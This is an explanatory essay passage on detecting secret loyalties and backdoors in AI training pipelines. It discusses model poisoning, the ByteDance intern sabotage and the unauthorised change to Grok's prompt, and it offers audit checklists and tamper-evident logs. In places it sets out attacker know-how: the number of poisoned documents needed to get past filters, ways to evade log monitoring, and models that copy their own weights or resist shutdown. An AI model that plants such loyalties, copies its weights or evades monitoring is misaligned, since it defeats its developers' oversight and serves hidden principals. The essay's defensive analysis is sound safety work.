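AI models now write training code and generate training data, so they help build their successors, as a compiler does. A secretly loyal model could use this role to pass on its loyalty. Reading the data might not reveal this, since in the experiments on subliminal learning, traits passed between models through lists of numbers that looked harmless, as Thompson's source code did.

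Wheeler's test still works for much of the conventional software in a training pipeline, such as the programs that load data and calculate rewards. A developer can rebuild these programs with a second set of tools and compare the results. The test works less well for models. If a developer distrusts the model that wrote its fine-tuning examples, it could have another company's model write new examples from the same instructions, then train a second successor on them. But the two models would write different examples, so the two successors would have different weights even if nobody had planted anything.

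The developer would have to compare how the successors behave instead. If one successor favours a politician or tries to save its own weights, and the other doesn't, the difference would be worth investigating. This is much weaker than Wheeler's test, because the two successors will differ in many innocent ways. Training small models on each set of examples would take less compute, although a small model might not learn a complicated behaviour.

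The second model also has to be independent. Two models could share a backdoor if they trained on the same poisoned web pages or if one learned from the other's answers. The same applies to AI systems that monitor training. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* notes that an attacker could compromise these monitors too, in which case defenders may need monitors from an independent source.

Thompson's lecture has a subtitle that suggests another approach: "Perhaps it is more important to trust the people who wrote the software."

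### The ByteDance intern

In October 2024, ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, confirmed it had dismissed an intern for interfering with the training of an AI model. The intern worked in a team that develops advertising technology, according to the South China Morning Post. ByteDance said the interference affected a research project but not its commercial products or its large language models.

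It is less clear what the intern changed. Yicai's *TikTok Owner ByteDance Confirms Intern Sabotaged AI Model Training* reports that he used malicious code, and mentions online rumours that he was unhappy with how the team allocated its resources. ByteDance said other rumours, of millions of dollars in losses and over 8,000 affected processors, were exaggerated.

ByteDance's engineers apparently knew that something was disrupting the training but had trouble finding the cause, according to the Chinese news outlet Jiemian, as cited in Cybersecurity Help's *ByteDance fires intern for allegedly sabotaging internal AI model*. The company dismissed the intern in August and reported the case to the intern's university and to industry associations. The public learned of it two months later, after a report circulated on WeChat. TechNode's *Doctoral intern dismissed for disrupting ByteDance AI training*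 (2024) argued that the case showed an urgent need for stronger security, since companies often give interns critical roles.

This was sabotage rather than a planted behaviour, which probably made it easier to notice. Engineers investigate when training keeps failing, because the failures waste expensive computing time. Someone planting a backdoor would want the training to go well. If ByteDance's engineers struggled to trace a visible disruption, they would probably have had more trouble tracing a change that caused none.

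### The change to Grok's instructions

On 14 May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began telling users of the social network X about "white genocide" in South Africa, even in replies to posts about unrelated subjects such as baseball. xAI said that somebody had made an unauthorised change to Grok's system prompt at about 3:15 that morning that directed the chatbot to give a particular response on a political topic. The company said that this person, whom it did not name, had circumvented its process for reviewing such changes.

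xAI promised three new controls. It would publish Grok's system prompts so that anyone could inspect changes, add checks to stop employees from changing a prompt without review, and have staff monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

The change affected a prompt, so it is weak evidence of how well xAI protected its training. A prompt is short, changes to it take effect at once, and a company can reverse them within minutes. A change to the training data might not affect users for months, and by then the company may need to retrain the model to undo it. Prompts are also easier to publish than training data, although outsiders have to trust the company that the published prompt is the one in use.

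Users noticed the change within hours because Grok brought up South Africa when nobody had asked about it. If the new instruction had applied only to questions about South Africa, it might have gone unnoticed much longer. The case shows that a review process is of little use if an employee can bypass it.

### What to look for in a training pipeline

A reviewer who had full access to a training pipeline could check at least the following:

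| Part of the pipeline | What to check | What could still escape |
|---|---|---|
| Data sources | Web addresses and dates; which model wrote each synthetic example; how purchased data reached the developer | Poison that looks harmless and comes from a genuine source |
| Filters | Who can change them; whether they catch known bad examples | Kinds of poison that nobody tested |
| Rewards | Whether copying files or avoiding shutdown can raise a score | A reward that does this only in rare situations |
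| Training environments | What the simulated machines contain, and what agents can reach from them | A habit that agents learn from many small cues |
| Order of runs | Which data and rewards came at which stage; any run that was not in the plan | A short run on machines missing from the records |
| Approvals | Who proposed and approved each change, and why | Two people working together, or an order from above |
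| Logs | Who can edit or delete them; whether copies exist elsewhere | An entry that was false from the start |

The review has to include the pretraining data. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) describes agents whose backdoors came from poisoned pretraining examples and survived later training that was entirely clean. That later training included fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, much as a real developer would do them. A developer that checks only its fine-tuning data could therefore miss the source of a backdoor.

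Filters alone are unlikely to catch everything. If *k* poisoned documents are enough to plant a backdoor and a filter removes a share *r* of them, an attacker has to supply

*k* / (1 − *r*)

documents. With *k* = 250 and a filter that removes 99.9%, that is 250,000 documents. Banerjee and Aarne calculate that this would still be only about 0.0003% of the text in a hypothetical dataset of 100 trillion tokens. The calculation assumes that 250 documents would be enough for such a large model, which nobody has shown. It also ignores clean text that the filter removes by mistake, so a stricter filter could make the model worse.

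Someone could also tamper with the filter itself. Banerjee and Aarne suggest planting known bad examples to see whether the filter still catches them. This would reveal whether someone had switched off or badly weakened the filter. It would probably not reveal a change that lets through a single kind of document, unless the planted examples included that kind.

Rewards are easier to test than data in one respect, because a reviewer can run the reward program on invented cases. For example, the reviewer could take a record of an agent finishing a task and make a second version in which the agent also copies its weights to another machine. If the second version gets a higher score, the program rewards copying. The reviewer would then need to find out whether someone intended this or wrote a careless rule. Rewards from another AI model are harder to check this way, because the score may depend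 on details the reviewer didn't vary.

The most useful record for judging intent may be a plain description of what each change was for. Banerjee and Aarne recommend that developers log who approved a model's deployment, what tests it went through and how the model should behave. If a model later tries to copy itself and no approved change mentions this, either the behavior is a by-product of training or someone concealed the purpose of a change. An investigator could look for the change that caused the behavior and ask its author to explain.

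### Datasets and checkpoints from outside

Many companies build on datasets and partly trained models (checkpoints) they did not make. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, for Microsoft, November 2026) describes how either can carry an attack into a coding agent and make it run an attacker's code. A reviewer needs to trace the origin of both, because fine-tuning on clean data may leave in place a backdoor already in the checkpoint, and poisoned data can add one to a genuine checkpoint.

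Microsoft's work from the same week on small edits to weights led to similar advice. TechRadar's *'Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code'* lists verifying where a model came from, comparing its weights with the original, restricting what agents can execute and monitoring what they do. Comparing weights is less useful once a company has fine-tuned the checkpoint on a suspicious dataset, because fine-tuning itself changes the weights.

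TechRadar also reports that Claude worked out much of the editing technique by itself after the researcher asked whether someone could plant a backdoor without retraining a model. An AI agent that can modify checkpoints should therefore need approval for its changes, just as an employee does.

### Logs that nobody can quietly rewrite

An investigation may begin months after someone planted a behaviour, which leaves plenty of time to tidy up the records. Banerjee and Aarne recommend storage that allows people to add entries but not to change them. A developer can also link the entries with hashes:

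*h*ₙ = *H*(*e*ₙ, *h*ₙ₋₁)

where *e*ₙ is the newest entry, *h*ₙ₋₁ is the hash stored with the entry before it, and *H* is the function that computes the new hash. If someone later alters the fifth entry, its hash changes, and so does every hash after it.

Someone who controls the whole log could still alter an entry and recalculate all the later hashes. The developer can guard against this by regularly giving the latest hash to an outsider, such as an auditor. The outsider can't learn the log's contents from the hash, but a rewritten log will no longer match it. This protects only what is in the log, so it won't expose a training run that an engineer never recorded.

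Storage is another obstacle. Banerjee and Aarne would ideally like developers to keep the weights, data, settings and random numbers for every training step, but acknowledge that this would create major storage bottlenecks. A list of small changes and approvals, by contrast, takes very little space.

### One dishonest employee or a dishonest leadership

If changes to data, rewards and filters all need a second person's approval, a lone insider has to recruit an accomplice or deceive a colleague. Deception is probably the bigger danger, because a reviewer of a pull request with 50,000 new training examples may read only ten. The rule works best if the reviewer has time to examine the change, understands it and does not depend on its author for promotion.

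Banerjee and Aarne also suggest dividing the work on data filters between teams, so that no one insider understands all the filters. They point out that this slows the work and gives more power to the few people who still know the whole system.

None of this would stop leaders who wanted the behaviour. Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* warns that the leaders of an AI project could deliberately build systems that are secretly loyal to them, such as military robots that pass their security tests and later take part in a coup. The leaders could approve every change themselves, appoint the reviewers, or describe the training as a test of the company's defences. The logs might then be complete and contain no violations of the rules.

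That leaves employees who are willing to report what they know and outsiders who can investigate. Banerjee and Aarne mention Volkswagen and Theranos as examples of unaccountable power, and the two cases show how each group can help. University researchers measured the emissions of Volkswagen's cars on the road and found far more than in laboratory tests. It took pressure from regulators to make the company admit that it had installed software to cheat the tests. At Theranos, which claimed to have a new kind of blood test, employees told regulators and a journalist what was happening inside the company.

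The chance that someone will speak up depends a great deal on how many people know. If each of *n* people would independently report a secret with probability *q*, the chance of at least one report is

1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

With *q* = 5%, this is about 92% for 50 people but only 14% for three. These figures are only illustrative, because real colleagues influence each other and many might not realise what they were working on. But they suggest that automating AI research could make leaders harder to catch, because three executives with a capable AI agent might be able to do what once took a whole team.

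A whistleblower can also make an outside audit much more effective. An auditor who re-runs randomly chosen segments of training will probably miss a single altered segment, but an employee who knows the date or the name of the dataset could tell the auditor which segment to check.

### Do defenders have the advantage?

In *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, Dave Banerjee argues that secret loyalties are easier to defend against than accidental misalignment. Two of his five reasons are that few people are plausible principals and that models from different companies are unlikely to share a secret loyalty.

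Banerjee suggests that a method for planting a loyalty may also provide a way to detect it. Defenders could plant loyalties in their own models, study what these have in common and look for the same signs elsewhere. He calls this a weak claim and says only that it is possible. Kaneko's theorem gives it some support by showing that a defender can sometimes reconstruct a trigger rule by repeating the attacker's training. But the backdoors of Goldwasser and colleagues are a counterexample in principle, because they remain undetectable without the key even though the method for building them is public.

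Banerjee also expects attackers to get automated AI researchers to do the work. The attacker would have to give the AI fairly clear instructions, which defenders could look for in logs of conversations with AI systems. This seems like a good way to catch an ordinary employee who uses the company's own tools. An attacker could avoid detection by running an open-weight model elsewhere or splitting the request into parts that look harmless. An executive might be able to turn off the monitoring.

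Banerjee's remaining reason is that catching an attacker helps prevent further attacks. A company can fire a researcher who planted a loyalty, and prosecutors can charge them, whereas accidental misalignment may come back in the next training run. Investigators must first identify the attacker, which is difficult if they know only whom the model favours. Banerjee accepts that this approach works less well against governments, which are hard to prosecute or keep out of a network.

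Banerjee's comparison with accidental misalignment seems right when an honest company is looking for an intruder, but it is much less reassuring when the company itself is the suspect. Outsiders can question a model about likely principals and compare it with models from other companies, but they can't read the company's internal conversations or dismiss its executives. Banerjee is most worried about company leaders and governments. He also thinks it more likely than not that one company will pull far ahead of the others, which would leave outsiders with no comparable model to check that company's model against.

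### What the companies disclose

AI companies have published more about preventing the theft of their models than about preventing tampering with them. In May 2025, for example, Anthropic announced stronger security that it said was meant to make model weights harder to steal. The measures included two-person approval for access to the weights and stricter control of software changes. These measures should also make it harder for one employee to replace the weights, but they don't show who can add examples to the training data or change a reward.

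Banerjee and Aarne describe a similar imbalance in the guidance available to companies. The research organisation RAND has published a detailed framework for protecting weights from theft, but Banerjee and Aarne found no equivalent for protecting a model's integrity, and they want the US standards institute NIST to write one. They also recommend that the government organise exercises in which security companies try to poison frontier models, to test whether a developer's controls work in practice.

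In May 2026, Banerjee wrote that he was not confident that the leading companies had the monitoring, logging and security his argument depends on. The companies could address part of that doubt without revealing trade secrets by publishing how many people can change training data without a second approval and whether any of them are executives.
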